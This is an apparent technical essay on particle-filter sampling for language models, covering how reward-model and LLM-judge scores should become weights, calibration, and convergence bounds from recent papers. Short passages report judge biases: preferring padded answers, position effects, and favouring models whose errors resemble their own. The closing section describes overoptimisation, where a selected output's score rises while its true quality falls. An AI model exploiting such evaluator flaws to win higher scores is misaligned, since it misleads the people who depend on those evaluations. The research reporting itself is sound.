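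The judge's scoring scale also affects the rules differently. Under the proportional rule, scores of 8 and 4 give a ratio of 2 to 1. If the prompt asks for scores from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, and the judge shifts every score down by one, the ratio becomes 7 to 3. A softmax is unaffected by this shift but very sensitive to the units. Under a softmax, scores of 8 and 4 give a ratio of 55 to 1, while the same judgments written as 0.8 and 0.4 give 1.5 to 1.

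Many programs multiply the score by a constant $\beta$, the inverse temperature, before the softmax. At $\beta=0$ all particles have equal weights, and as $\beta$ grows the particle with the highest score gets nearly all the weight. With $\beta=5$, particle A has 76%. No value of $\beta$ reproduces the proportional rule, because giving a score of 0.8 twice the weight of 0.4 requires $\beta=1.7$, while giving 0.4 twice the weight of 0.2 requires $\beta=3.5$. If a program only offers a softmax, users can still apply the proportional rule by passing in the logarithms of the scores.

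### What Puri and colleagues' filter does

Puri and colleagues start from a probabilistic model much like the one above. In their model, a checker accepts or rejects each step of a solution, and the process reward model's score is the probability that it accepts. Their target is the distribution of solutions in which the checker accepts every step, and they update each particle's weight by multiplying it by the particle's new score.

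Their resampling formula then applies a softmax to these weights. The pseudocode for the repeated version of the filter instead takes a softmax of the reward model's current scores. Red Hat Research Quarterly's summer 2026 account of the method also describes the selection as softmax-weighted. A softmax of the four raw scores above gives particle A 35% of the weight, rather than the 44% it should have under the probabilistic model.

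The softmax also changes the target. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so after several rounds the filter favours runs with a high sum of scores, whereas the stated target depends on the product. Puri and colleagues' theorem about the expected accuracy of their samples refers to the stated target. It would apply to softmax resampling only if the program then divided each survivor's proper weight by the probability used to select it, which the pseudocode doesn't do. This doesn't undermine the benchmark results, which measure how often the returned answer is correct, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

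Giannone and colleagues are similarly inconsistent. They introduce the reward as an approximation to a probability, then treat it as an unnormalised log-likelihood and exponentiate it. A score of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.8 under the first reading and 2.23 under the second. Their experiments probably used scores on a wider scale than their formula suggests, because the entropic correction would never switch on if the scores were raw probabilities.

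The team's software is *its_hub*, a library by Kai Xu and the Red Hat AI Innovation Team. Its examples pass a reward model and a step generator to the particle filter but don't specify a weighting rule, so a user has to read the resampling function to find it. A quick test is to give that function the scores 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and print the selection probabilities. The first probability will be 44% if the rule is proportional, 35% if it is a softmax of the raw scores, and 72% if it is a softmax of the log-odds.

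### Combining the scores of several steps

A process reward model often returns one score per step, and the program has to combine them before it can compute a weight. If a partial solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.95, the last score is 0.95, the minimum is 0.5 and the product is 0.43. The solution looks excellent if the program uses only the last score, but the doubtful second step lowers both the minimum and the product.

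Puri and colleagues compared these three methods and a fourth, which they call model aggregation, on 100 MATH500 questions. Model aggregation uses the reward model to give a single score to the question and the entire partial answer together. It improved most as the number of particles grew. This makes sense given the weight defined by Bayes' rule, because the chance of success depends on the whole text so far, and a later step may repair an earlier mistake or build on it.

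The same researchers nonetheless describe the product as their default because it matches their probabilistic model. The software has used both methods. A benchmark command on the package page of an earlier release (Red Hat's *A Python library for inference-time scaling LLMs*) selects model aggregation, while the particle filter examples in *its_hub* select the product. Someone who copies an example may therefore not be using the procedure that did best in the ablation.

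The choice of reward model mattered too. Puri and colleagues tested four, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was consistently the best. EurusPRM-Stage2 did poorly with few particles but caught up at the largest budgets, so testing it with eight particles would be a misleading guide to its results with 128. Both comparisons used only 100 questions, so small differences could be due to chance.

### Counting the same evidence repeatedly

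Multiplying step scores is correct if each score is the probability that the step is valid, given that all earlier ones are. The product is then the probability that the whole solution is valid. If each score instead estimates the final chance of success, it already takes the earlier steps into account, and multiplying the scores counts those steps again.

If one run scores 0.9 and another scores 0.8 in each of ten rounds, and each score estimates the chance of a correct ending, then the first run is 1.125 times as likely to be correct as the second. Multiplying each run's ten scores instead gives a ratio of $(0.9/0.8)^{10}$, or about 3.2 to 1. The increase is unjustified because the scores after the first round only repeat the same estimate.

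Golowich and colleagues avoid this by dividing each score by its parent's score. The first run then has a ratio of $0.9/0.9=1$ in every round after the first, so a score that stays the same has no further effect. The next table shows how strongly various rules favour the first run over the second after ten rounds, compared with the base model.

| Weight used in every round | Preference for the 0.9 run |
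|---|---|
| Latest score divided by the parent's score | 1.1 to 1 |
| Softmax of the latest score | 2.7 to 1 |
| Latest score | 3.2 to 1 |
| Softmax of the product of all scores so far | 9.9 to 1 |
| Product of all scores so far | about 650 to 1 |

The last row shows what happens if a program resamples by the running product in each round without dividing by the parent's product. The first step's score then counts ten times, the second's nine times, and so on. This mistake is easy to make because multiplying old weights by new scores is correct when the program doesn't resample. Resampling already turns a particle's weight into copies, so the program must reset the weights to be equal afterward.

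The same fix works for a softmax. The program subtracts the parent's score from the new score before exponentiating, and the differences add up to the final score minus the starting score. For the two runs above, this gives a ratio of 1.1 to 1.

Products also penalise solutions for having more steps. Twenty steps scored 0.9 each give a product of 0.12, while five steps scored 0.8 each give 0.33. The penalty is reasonable if the scores measure whether each step is valid, because a longer argument has more places to fail. Otherwise, the filter favours models that put more text into each step.

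It isn't always clear which kind of score a reward model returns. According to Puri and colleagues, the Qwen reward model's training combined estimates of final success from sampled continuations with judgments by models or people. Its scores may therefore fall between the two definitions, and only a test on labelled solutions can show how to use them.

A scorer's consistency can be checked without labels. The chance of success from a partial text equals the average chance over its possible next steps, weighted by how often the base model writes them. An accurate scorer should therefore give continuations the same score as their parent on average. In the four-particle example, the parent's score is 0.4 and the continuations average 0.45, a difference that could easily be chance with only four samples. If the average rises from parent to continuation across hundreds of texts, the scorer is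 inconsistent. Passing this check is only weak evidence that a scorer is accurate, because one that always returns 0.5 would also pass.

### Noise in a score and noise in a weight

A judge that samples its answers can give the same text different scores. Exponentiating the score makes this variation favour some outputs over others, even if the noise averages out to zero.

Suppose that the program uses $e^{\beta s}$ as the weight, and that the judge's score is the correct value plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average weight is then too high by a factor of

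$$e^{\beta^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

With $\beta=5$ and $\sigma=0.3$, this factor is 3.1. An upward error raises the weight by more than an equal downward error lowers it, so the two don't cancel. On average, an output whose scores vary this much gets about three times the weight of an equally good output whose scores don't vary. This is equivalent to adding $\beta\sigma^2/2$, here 0.225, to its score. A confusing answer with an average score of 0.6 thus gets the same average weight as a clear one that always scores 0.825.

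The argument doesn't require a normal distribution. If the judge returns 0.3 half the time and 0.9 the other half, the average weight is still 2.4 times the weight for a steady 0.6. In a small population, noise also affects the total that the program divides by, which reduces the advantage somewhat.

Calling the judge several times helps if the program averages the scores before exponentiating. With five independent scores, this cuts the variance to a fifth and the factor from 3.1 to 1.25. Exponentiating each score first and then averaging the five weights makes the result vary less between attempts, but the factor stays at 3.1, so the result is equally wrong on average.

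Noise in the weight has a much milder effect, provided the weight has the right average. Suppose a judge accepts one partial solution 80% of the time and another 40% of the time. A program could call the judge once for each, giving a weight of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. In a large population, partial solutions of the first kind would still receive twice as many copies as those of the second. Statisticians use this principle in random-weight particle filters when they cannot calculate a weight but can produce a random, non-negative estimate of it. Fearnhead, Papaspiliopoulos and Roberts (2008) developed such a filter in *Particle filters for partially observed diffusions*.

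The drawback is more randomness in which texts survive. A single accept-or-reject call still eliminates the better solution 20% of the time. Using the share of acceptances in ten calls as the weight gives the same average with much less variance. In both cases, the weights are unbiased only as estimates of how often this judge accepts a text. If the judge accepts a false proof 90% of the time, more calls only give a more precise estimate of that rate.

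When a weight is the ratio of a particle's score to its parent's, the program should store each particle's score and reuse it as the parent's score in the next round. The intermediate scores then cancel across rounds, along with their noise. If the program instead calls the judge again for the parent, the two scores can differ, and dividing by a noisy score creates a bias. For example, if the parent's score is 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability, its mean is 0.4, but the average of $1/0.3$ and $1/0.5$ is 2.67, whereas $1/0.4$ is 2.5. The error is 7% for one round and can build up over many.

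### Measuring what a score means

Whatever the formula, working out how much weight a judge's 9 should get requires outputs whose correctness is already known. The user collects outputs of the base model on tasks similar to the real ones, has the judge score them with the same prompt it will use later, and counts how often correct and wrong outputs receive each score. The correctness labels have to come from a more reliable source than the judge, such as an answer key or a person who knows the subject.

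Suppose that 60% of the correct outputs and 20% of the wrong ones score 9 or more. Such a score is then three times as common among correct outputs, and this factor of 3 is its likelihood ratio. To update a belief about a particular output, multiply the odds that it is correct by the ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{score})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{score})}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

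If the base model is right 20% of the time, the odds start at 1 to 4. A score of 9 or more raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. A score below 9 has a likelihood ratio of $0.4/0.8=0.5$ and lowers the probability to 11%. On a harder task with a starting probability of 5%, a score of 9 or more would raise it to only 14%.

These probabilities can serve as weights. An output that scores 9 or more gets a weight of 0.43 and any other output gets 0.11, a ratio of 3.9 to 1. For scores of 9 and 6, using the raw scores as weights would give a ratio of only 1.5 to 1, and a softmax would give 20 to 1, but neither ratio depends on how well the judge can tell right from wrong.

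A weighted draw with these numbers favors high-scoring outputs less than a user may want. In a large population, it returns a correct output 30% of the time, while picking at random among outputs that score 9 or more does so 43% of the time. The weighted draw selects many low-scoring outputs because they are numerous and some are correct.

The estimates require many labels. Even with 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs, the 95% confidence interval for a measured ratio of 3 is about 2 to 4.6, which puts the resulting probability between 33% and 53%. A separate estimate for every score on a ten-point scale would be much less certain, particularly for top scores that few wrong outputs receive. If none of the 100 wrong outputs gets a 10, the true rate of 10s among wrong outputs could still be 3%. Merging neighbouring scores into a few groups is usually better.

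The user also has to separate scores that the judge or reward model produced from placeholders that the software records. When every response in a best-of-N run is identical, *its_hub* skips the scorer and records a score of 1 for each. This saves a call and doesn't affect which response is chosen, but a calibration set that included these scores would treat agreement among the runs as a perfect score. The library also scores duplicate responses only once and copies the score to each, so duplicates don't provide independent measurements of the judge's noise.

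Calibration on ordinary runs doesn't carry over to runs that the same scorer has already selected. After many rounds of resampling, the surviving texts include a disproportionate number that the scorer overrates, so a final score of 0.9 for a survivor is weaker evidence than 0.9 for a fresh run. The user has to label a sample of survivors to learn what quality that score indicates.

### Asking the same judge five times

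Repeated calls to the same judge are not independent evidence, because they share a model, a prompt and blind spots. Suppose the judge with a likelihood ratio of 3 scores an output five times and gives it 9 or more each time. Treating the calls as independent would give a combined ratio of $3^5=243$ and raise the probability that the output is correct from 20% to 98%, which is far too high. If the judge's answer never varies, the second to fifth calls add nothing and the probability remains 43%.

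Most judges fall between these extremes. Suppose that half of the correct outputs always score 9 or more, and the other half score that high on 20% of calls. Among the wrong outputs, 15% contain an error that the judge never detects and always score 9 or more, while the rest score that high on 6% of calls. One high score then has a likelihood ratio of about 3, as before. Five high scores in a row occur for about 50% of correct outputs and 15% of wrong ones, which gives a ratio of 3.3. The probability that the output is correct rises to 45%, only two points more than after one call.

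The solution is to calibrate the whole set of calls as one scorer. The user runs all five on the labelled outputs and counts how often correct outputs and wrong outputs each receive five high scores, four, and so on. This does not require assuming that the calls are independent. The same procedure works for two different judges, whose errors may also overlap.

### Judge errors that depend on the output

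An average likelihood ratio can hide large differences between kinds of output. Suppose half of the correct outputs and half of the wrong ones are long. Among long outputs, 80% of the correct ones and 35% of the wrong ones score 9 or more. Among short outputs, the rates are 40% and 5%. The overall rates are again 60% and 20%. If an output has a 20% chance of being correct before scoring, a score of 9 or more raises that chance to 36% for a long output and 67% for a short one. A filter that uses the average of 43% for both long and short outputs will systematically copy too many long ones.

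Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found biases of this sort early on, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They asked judges to compare two answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. They also padded answers with reworded copies of list items the answers already contained. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time and GPT-4 9% of the time. Those models are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about current judges. But the wide gap between two judges of the same period suggests that each new judge needs its own test, and both tests are easy to repeat.

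The order of the candidates matters most when a judge sees several at once, so the program should shuffle them. One of the *its_hub* examples sets up such a "groupwise" judge to choose among four answers. The result also depends on the other candidates, so the winner of a weak group may be worse than a loser in a strong one. This makes the result unsuitable as a weight unless the user calibrates it separately.

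That example also uses gpt-4o-mini both to write the answers and to judge them. If the model has learned something false, it may write the error and then give it a high score. If such errors raise the share of wrong outputs scoring 9 or more from 20% to 50%, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, and a high score moves the probability only from 20% to 23%.

Using a judge from another company reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that judges give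 higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. A likelihood ratio measured on one model's outputs can therefore be too optimistic for another model's outputs, even if both models are equally accurate.

### Overconfident process reward models

Puri and colleagues found one process reward model to be the best of four. Giannone and colleagues later found that the same model was consistently overconfident about partial solutions, so a model can evidently rank solutions well without giving realistic probabilities.

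How much harm this does depends on the weighting rule. Suppose two openings have true chances of 0.30 and 0.25, and the reward model scores them 0.95 and 0.85. Their weights should have a ratio of 1.2 to 1. The proportional rule and a softmax of the raw scores both give about 1.1 to 1, which is slightly too flat, while the log-odds rule gives 3.4 to 1. The log-odds rule magnifies small differences between scores close to 1, which is where overconfident scores lie. Giannone and colleagues' explanation, that overconfidence causes early collapse, is therefore much more plausible for a filter that uses log-odds than for one that uses the scores directly.

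Part of the overconfidence may arise because the chance of success from a partial solution depends on which model finishes it, and a weak model is less likely to succeed than a strong one. In *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), Park and colleagues report that process reward models overestimate the chance of success, particularly when a smaller language model completes the solution. They correct the scores with quantile regression, a statistical method they use to relate the reward model's output to measured success rates.

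A simpler correction is to group partial solutions by score and how far along they are, and replace each score with the success rate of its group. If early scores contain little information, the success rates of the early groups will be similar, and so will the weights. The filter would then keep its early population varied without a special temperature schedule. Entropic filtering has the same goal but doesn't check whether the differences between scores are justified.

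Giannone and colleagues chose their approach partly because calibration beforehand is often infeasible or takes a lot of computation for methods that use ready-made models. Running 32 continuations from one partial solution for each of 128 problems takes 4,096 continuations, and each estimated success rate near 40% would still have a standard error of nine percentage points. Pooling many partial solutions into groups makes the averages more precise. This much computation makes more sense for a system that will answer thousands of similar questions than for a single hard problem. Replacing the base model means repeating the measurement, even if the reward model stays the same.

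## What more particles guarantee, and about what

As the number of particles N grows, the output of a particle filter approaches the target distribution. Golowich and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error that remains for any N. Their theorem covers a filter that divides each score by the parent's score, resamples by independent draws in every round, and returns one finished particle by a weighted draw. The scores of unfinished outputs may be wrong, but the score of a finished output must equal the true reward, which on a mathematics problem is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

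### The main theorem

The theorem measures error by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. When the final scores are exact, the target contains only correct outputs, so a distance of 0.1 means that the filter returns a correct output at least 90% of the time. For $H$ steps and $N$ particles, the distance between the filter's output distribution and the target satisfies

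$$D_{\text{TV}}\le\sqrt{\frac{H^2\,C_{\text{act}}\,(C_{\chi^2}+1)}{N}}.$$

$C_{\text{act}}$ is the largest factor by which one step can raise the true chance of success. If a partial solution has a 40% chance and its best next step raises this to 80%, $C_{\text{act}}$ is at least 2. Golowich and colleagues call it action-level coverage, because it also reflects how rare the useful steps are under the base model. If success depends on a step that the base model writes once in a thousand attempts, $C_{\text{act}}$ is at least 1,000.

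$C_{\chi^2}$ describes the errors in the scores of unfinished outputs. After each step there are two distributions over partial outputs. Weighting the base model's partial outputs by their true chances of success gives $\pi^*$, and weighting them by the scorer's estimates gives $\hat\pi$. The chi-squared divergence between them is

$$D_{\chi^2}=\sum_x \frac{\pi^*(x)^2}{\hat\pi(x)}-1,$$

and $C_{\chi^2}$ is an upper limit on this value at every step. With perfect scores it is 0. It is 1 if the scorer puts half of the total weight on hopeless texts and distributes the other half correctly. Uniform overconfidence doesn't change it. The expensive mistake is a very low score for a text that would have ended well, because $\hat\pi(x)$ is in the denominator. A single score of zero for such a text makes the divergence infinite.

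A few bad scores can therefore make the bound useless. Golowich and colleagues prove a second version of the bound for this case. It treats as lost any text that the scorer underrates by more than a chosen factor, and adds those texts' share of the target at each step to the error. Once that factor is fixed, the added error does not change with N.

### How many particles the bound requires

Suppose a solution has 20 steps, no step can more than double the chance of success, and $C_{\chi^2}$ is 1. The numerator is then $20^2\times2\times2=1{,}600$. For a bound of 0.1 on the distance, $1{,}600/N$ must equal 0.01, so N is 160,000. With 32 particles, the bound is $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7. The distance can never exceed 1, so the bound provides no information until N is above 1,600. Halving the bound takes four times as many particles, and so does keeping it the same when the number of steps doubles.

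This upper bound holds for every base model and scorer that satisfy the two conditions, including the least favourable combinations, so a filter with 32 particles can do far better than the bound. The bound is more useful for seeing which changes matter than for predicting how well a particular filter will do.

One such change is to lengthen the steps. Merging pairs of steps halves $H$ but can square $C_{\text{act}}$. In the example, going from 20 steps to 10 lowers the product $H^2C_{\text{act}}$ from 800 to 400. With a single step, which means scoring only finished outputs, $C_{\text{act}}$ can be as high as $2^{20}$, and the product is then about a million. Intermediate scores can therefore make the product grow with the square of the output's length instead of exponentially.

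### A perfect process reward model still leaves an error

Even with perfect scores, the ordinary filter needs on the order of $\sqrt H$ particles. Golowich and colleagues prove this with a base model that writes $H$ binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every 1 doubles the value of the text, and the scorer computes these values exactly. In the target distribution, each digit is therefore 1 with probability 2/3.

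A filter with two particles doesn't reach 2/3. A quarter of the time both particles write a 1, so the next draw is certain to select a 1. Half of the time only one does, and the draw selects it with probability 2/3. The total is $\tfrac14+\tfrac12\times\tfrac23$, or 58.3%. This falls short because the number of copies is fixed, so when both particles have the better digit, neither is more likely to be selected for having it. With 32 particles the figure is 66.2%, still slightly below 66.7%.

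The shortfall is in the same direction at every step, so it accumulates. Over $H$ steps, the average number of 1s is too low by about $0.15H/N$, while the number of 1s in samples from the target has a standard deviation of about $0.47\sqrt H$. To keep the error small compared with this spread, $N$ must be large compared with $\sqrt H$. This requirement is mild in practice, since $\sqrt H$ is only about 17 for 300 steps. It matters mainly because a one-particle method with a perfect scorer samples from the target exactly, by choosing each next step with probability proportional to the base model's probability times the score.

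In this example the error falls as $1/N$, whereas the general bound falls only as $1/\sqrt N$. In their March 2026 paper, Golowich and colleagues left open how many particles a filter needs in the worst case.

### Two repairs by rejection sampling

Their first repair removes the competition between particles. To build the next population, the program picks a random survivor, lets the model extend it by one step, and accepts the result with probability

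$$\frac{\text{new score}}{\eta\times\text{parent's score}},$$

where $\eta$ is at least as large as any ratio of a new score to its parent's. It repeats this until it has N accepted texts. If the parent's score is 0.4 and $\eta$ is 2, the program always accepts an extension that scores 0.8, accepts one that scores 0.4 half of the time, and accepts one that scores 0.2 a quarter of the time. The other particles have no influence on the decision.

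For the repaired filter, the bound on the distance is $H\sqrt{C_{\chi^2}/N}$, which is zero with perfect scores even if N is 1. In the 20-step example with $C_{\chi^2}=0.01$, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 through these bounds takes 80,800 particles for the ordinary filter and 400 for the repaired one. With $C_{\chi^2}=1$, the repaired filter's number rises to 40,000, so the repair helps most when the scorer is already good. The repaired filter also takes more computation per particle, because the model has to write about $\eta$ extensions for each extension the program keeps.

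The second repair leaves the filter as it is and sometimes discards its result. The program records the average weight of the particles in each round, then multiplies these averages and the prompt's score together to estimate the base model's success rate. This estimate is right on average for any N, but it varies between passes of the filter. Golowich and colleagues show that weighting each output by the estimate from its pass gives exactly the target distribution, again for any N. The program can therefore return the output with a probability proportional to the estimate, and otherwise start again.

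The probability cannot exceed 1, so a small error remains when an estimate is unusually high, but this error falls exponentially as $N$ grows. The proof requires a stronger condition on the scorer, that every score is within some factor $C_\infty$ of the truth. The required number of particles grows with $C_\infty^4$ as well as with $H$ and $C_{\text{act}}^2$. If the scores can be wrong by a factor of 3 instead of 2, about five times as many particles are needed.

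### The limit for methods without lookahead

Both repairs, like the ordinary filter, choose each step's survivors without using scores from later steps. Golowich and colleagues call such methods myopic and prove that all of them need at least on the order of $\log H/\log\log H$ particles in the worst case. This is true even if one step can at most double the chance of success and every score is within a factor of about 20 of the truth. With fewer particles, the method almost never returns certain outputs on some tasks, even though those outputs together make up at least half of the target.

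The proof uses scorers that react too late. Suppose the score shows whether a step was right only at the next step. A single particle must take one option before that information arrives. Two particles can try both options, but the task can contain a smaller problem of the same kind before the score arrives, leaving only one particle per option to solve it. Nesting such problems makes any fixed number of particles insufficient.

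The nested construction uses $N^{4N}$ steps to defeat N particles, which is more than 500,000 steps for three particles and about 4 billion for four. The result therefore places no practical limit on a solution with 20 or even 300 steps, but it does show that more particles cannot fully replace later information. The look-ahead option in Giannone and colleagues' entropic filter uses one later score, so it is not myopic under the definition. However, looking one step ahead would not be enough if the scorer reacts several steps late.

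### Backtracking

Another way to use late information is to delete text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm called VGB, which keeps one partial output and repeatedly either adds a step or removes the last one. The weight for removing the last step is the current text's score. The weight for adding a particular step is its probability under the base model times the score of the extended text.

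Suppose the current text scores 0.4 and has two equally likely next steps, which would score 0.6 and 0.2. The weights are 0.4 for going back and 0.3 and 0.1 for the two steps forward, so the algorithm goes back half the time. If the scorer had overrated the current text at 0.8, the algorithm would go back two thirds of the time. It enters an overrated text too often but also goes back from it more often, and in the long run these effects cancel. The finished outputs it reaches then have the target distribution, provided their own scores are exact.

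Without backtracking, small errors can build up. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, the base model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and an output is correct if it contains no *c*. The scorer is perfect except that it overrates any text ending in *a*. If it overrates these texts by 10%, the one-particle method that only goes forward writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. After 400 steps it has written about 210 *a*'s where the target has 200, a difference of one standard deviation. After 10,000 steps the difference is almost five standard deviations, and its outputs are easy to tell from the target's. All are still correct, so an accuracy test would not detect the problem.

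If every score is within a fixed factor of the truth, VGB needs on the order of $H^2$ moves before its position has nearly the right distribution. It may then be at an unfinished text, so the program may have to repeat the process about $H$ times, for a total of order $H^3$. A known modification reduces this total to $H^2$. VGB has to make its moves one after another, whereas a particle filter extends all its particles at once and finishes in $H$ rounds. Backtracking and filtering are still closely related. Golowich and colleagues found that the texts VGB visits have the same distribution as the particles of a filter in which each particle has a random number of children that doesn't depend on the others.

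Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on small tasks. In one, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, and both VGB and the forward-only method had access to the true final reward. They compared 1,000 correct outputs from each method with the target. VGB's error in the distribution of output lengths was 69.8, against 92.2 for the forward-only method, with standard errors of 8.0 and 6.6. The share of distinct outputs was almost the same, at 37.4% and 37.0%. They acknowledge that gaining VGB's benefits largely requires more computation.

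Developers often train process reward models by regression, which keeps the average squared difference between scores and outcomes small. But Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to sample well when only the absolute error of the scores is limited. On a hard problem, for example, one opening may have a 0.2% chance of success and another 0.02%. Errors of one percentage point look negligible in training but can hide this tenfold difference.

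### Errors in consistency from step to step

The conditions so far compare scores with true chances of success, which are expensive to measure. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, instead compare each partial output's score with the average score of its continuations, as in the consistency check described earlier. The Bellman error $\varepsilon$ is the largest relative difference between the two at any text. They also assume that one step never raises or lowers a score by more than a factor of $L$. For $T$ steps, they prove that a filter comes within a distance $\delta$ of its target if

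$$N\ge\frac{L^6\,T\,(1+\varepsilon)^{6(T-1)}}{2\delta}.$$

With 20 steps, $L=2$ and $\delta=0.1$, the numbers are as follows.

| Bellman error | Sufficient number of particles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6,400 |
| 1% | about 20,000 |
| 5% | about 1.7 million |
| 20% | about 7 trillion |

The error enters as a power because a small deviation at one step can repeat at every later one. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ as tasks get longer, the power stays bounded and the total computation grows only as $T^2$. Otherwise the computation can grow exponentially. This problem is not limited to filters, since Zhu and Lu prove that any method that samples from the base model and queries the scorer needs time of order $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$ in the worst case. For 20 steps and an error of 20%, that expression is only about 11, and the true requirement could be anywhere in the huge range between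 the two results.

This is consistent with VGB's polynomial running time, because Rohatgi and colleagues assume that the scores stay within a fixed factor of the truth over the whole output. But a fixed Bellman error allows the scores to drift further from the truth with every step.

Both of Zhu and Lu's assumptions apply to every possible text, so testing a sample of texts can reveal a violation but cannot rule one out. The limit on $L$ is also hard to satisfy. A scorer that lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.01 because of a fatal mistake requires $L$ to be at least 80, and the formula contains the sixth power of $L$.

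Zhu and Lu also analyse a method that generates complete runs one after another. At each step, it draws several candidates and chooses one with probability proportional to its score. When the run is complete, the method either keeps it or returns to the previous run, with a probability that corrects for the approximations made in generating it. The distance to the target falls exponentially with the number of runs, and the total computation grows roughly as $LT^3$.

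### When the final score is not the true reward

All of these results describe convergence to a distribution defined by the final score. Zhu and Lu allow that score to come from a model of human preferences, and the filter then converges to the outputs that this model scores highly. Rohatgi and colleagues state that convergence to the true target is impossible without exact final rewards.

How often the filter is then correct depends on three numbers. Let $p$ be the base model's chance of a correct output, $a$ the average final weight of its correct outputs, and $b$ the average final weight of its wrong ones. In an infinite population, correct outputs have a total weight of $pa$ and wrong ones a total weight of $(1-p)b$. A weighted draw is therefore correct with probability

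$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

With $p=0.2$, $a=0.9$ and $b=0.3$, this is $0.18/(0.18+0.24)$, or 43%. A larger population cannot raise the figure. Selection raises the probability of a correct answer above $p$ only if $a$ is greater than $b$. The ratio $a/b$ multiplies the odds of being correct, as a likelihood ratio does. Reaching 90% with the same base model would require a ratio of 36. If $p$ were 0.01, a ratio of 3 would give only 2.9%.

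The next table shows how quickly results approach the limit as the number of outputs, N, grows. It assumes that the program draws N finished outputs and returns one by a weighted draw, with one weight for all correct outputs and another for all wrong ones. The second scorer reverses the two weights, as could happen with a judge that scores confident errors above cautious correct answers.

| N | Correct, with $a=0.9$ and $b=0.3$ | Correct, with $a=0.3$ and $b=0.9$ |
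|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 28% | 12% |
| 4 | 34% | 9% |
| 32 | 42% | 8% |
| Infinite | 43% | 8% |

With the first scorer, 32 runs achieve nearly all of the possible gain. With the second, every increase in N makes the output worse, although the procedure converges exactly as expected from the theory.

The main theorem still applies to an imperfect final score if that score replaces the reward in all the definitions. Samples from the target are then correct 43% of the time, and samples from a filter within a distance of 0.1 of the target are correct between 33% and 53% of the time. More particles narrow this range around 43%.

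The scores of unfinished outputs don't appear in the formula, because they cancel over a complete run. A better process reward model reduces the number of particles needed to approach the limit, but only better final scores or a better base model can change the limit. The exception is a score of zero for an unfinished text that could have ended well, since this permanently removes its continuations. Using one model for both kinds of score, as the mathematics experiments do, makes the two effects hard to separate.

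The formula describes a weighted draw. If a program instead returns the highest-scoring particle, its result depends on which outputs receive the highest scores, and averages such as $a$ and $b$ do not determine that.

### Scorer error, sampling error and accuracy

Golowich and colleagues tested whether the quantities in their theorem predict how a real filter behaves. This is difficult on ordinary tasks because nobody can sample from the target to compare it with the filter's output. They therefore used one language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with one prompt defining the base model and another defining the target. The reward was a text's probability under the second prompt divided by its probability under the first, so the target was the model's output under the second prompt and could be sampled directly.

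To study scorer error, they made the two prompts identical, so that an accurate scorer would have nothing to correct. The prompt asked for a short story, such as one about a dragon negotiating peace with the last human kingdom. They built 50 faulty scorers, each of which pushed the early text towards a different style, such as a news article. The distortion faded as the story went on and was zero at the last of the 64 tokens, so the final scores were exact, as the theorem requires. They ran a 32-particle filter 200 times with each scorer.

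Scorers with larger errors produced larger sampling errors, with a correlation of 0.81. In a separate test with perfect scorers, sampling error also increased as useful steps became rarer under the base model. Sampling error fell as the number of particles increased from 2 to 128, and over this range the filter consistently did better than best-of-N.

The experiments support the direction of the theorem's claims more than its formula. Chi-squared divergences were too noisy to estimate, so the researchers measured scorer error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. They measured sampling error by comparing the average log-probability that the model gave to the filter's texts with the average it gave to samples from the target. They also report that the chi-squared divergences in these tasks were far larger than the number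 of particles. The bound gives no information in that case, but the filter still benefited from the scores.

In the test on ten MATH500 mathematics problems described earlier, the relationship often reversed, with sharper scores raising both accuracy and divergence from the ideal distribution. Golowich and colleagues measured accuracy on a randomly chosen final particle, which excludes the effect of picking the best one. They suspect that sharper scores remove some kinds of correct solution along with the wrong ones, and every missing kind counts as an error in the theorem.

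Accuracy and divergence can rise together. Suppose 10% of openings lead to a correct solution by algebra, 10% to a correct solution by geometry, and 80% to a wrong answer. A mild scorer gives them weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The divergence is 1.3, and 43% of the total weight is on openings that lead to a correct answer. A sharper scorer gives them weights of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.04. This almost eliminates geometry, and the divergence rises to 30, but 74% of the total weight is now on openings that lead to a correct answer.

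There may be a second reason for the reversal. In the story task, the final scores were exact, so changing the scorer did not change the target. On the mathematics problems, the reward model presumably also supplied the final scores, and sharpening those scores changes $a$ and $b$. If all correct outputs score 0.9 and all wrong ones 0.3, squaring the scores raises the limit from 43% to 69%. This gain depends on the scorer ranking correct outputs above wrong ones. If the two scores are swapped, squaring lowers the limit from 8% to 3%.

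## Choosing the highest score without overoptimising

Most programs return the output with the highest score instead of making a weighted draw. With few runs and a reasonable scorer, this is usually the better choice. With many runs, the highest score is extreme, either because the output is excellent or because the scorer overrated it by an unusually large amount. If overrated outputs become common enough among those selected, adding runs lowers true quality while still raising the score, which is called overoptimisation.

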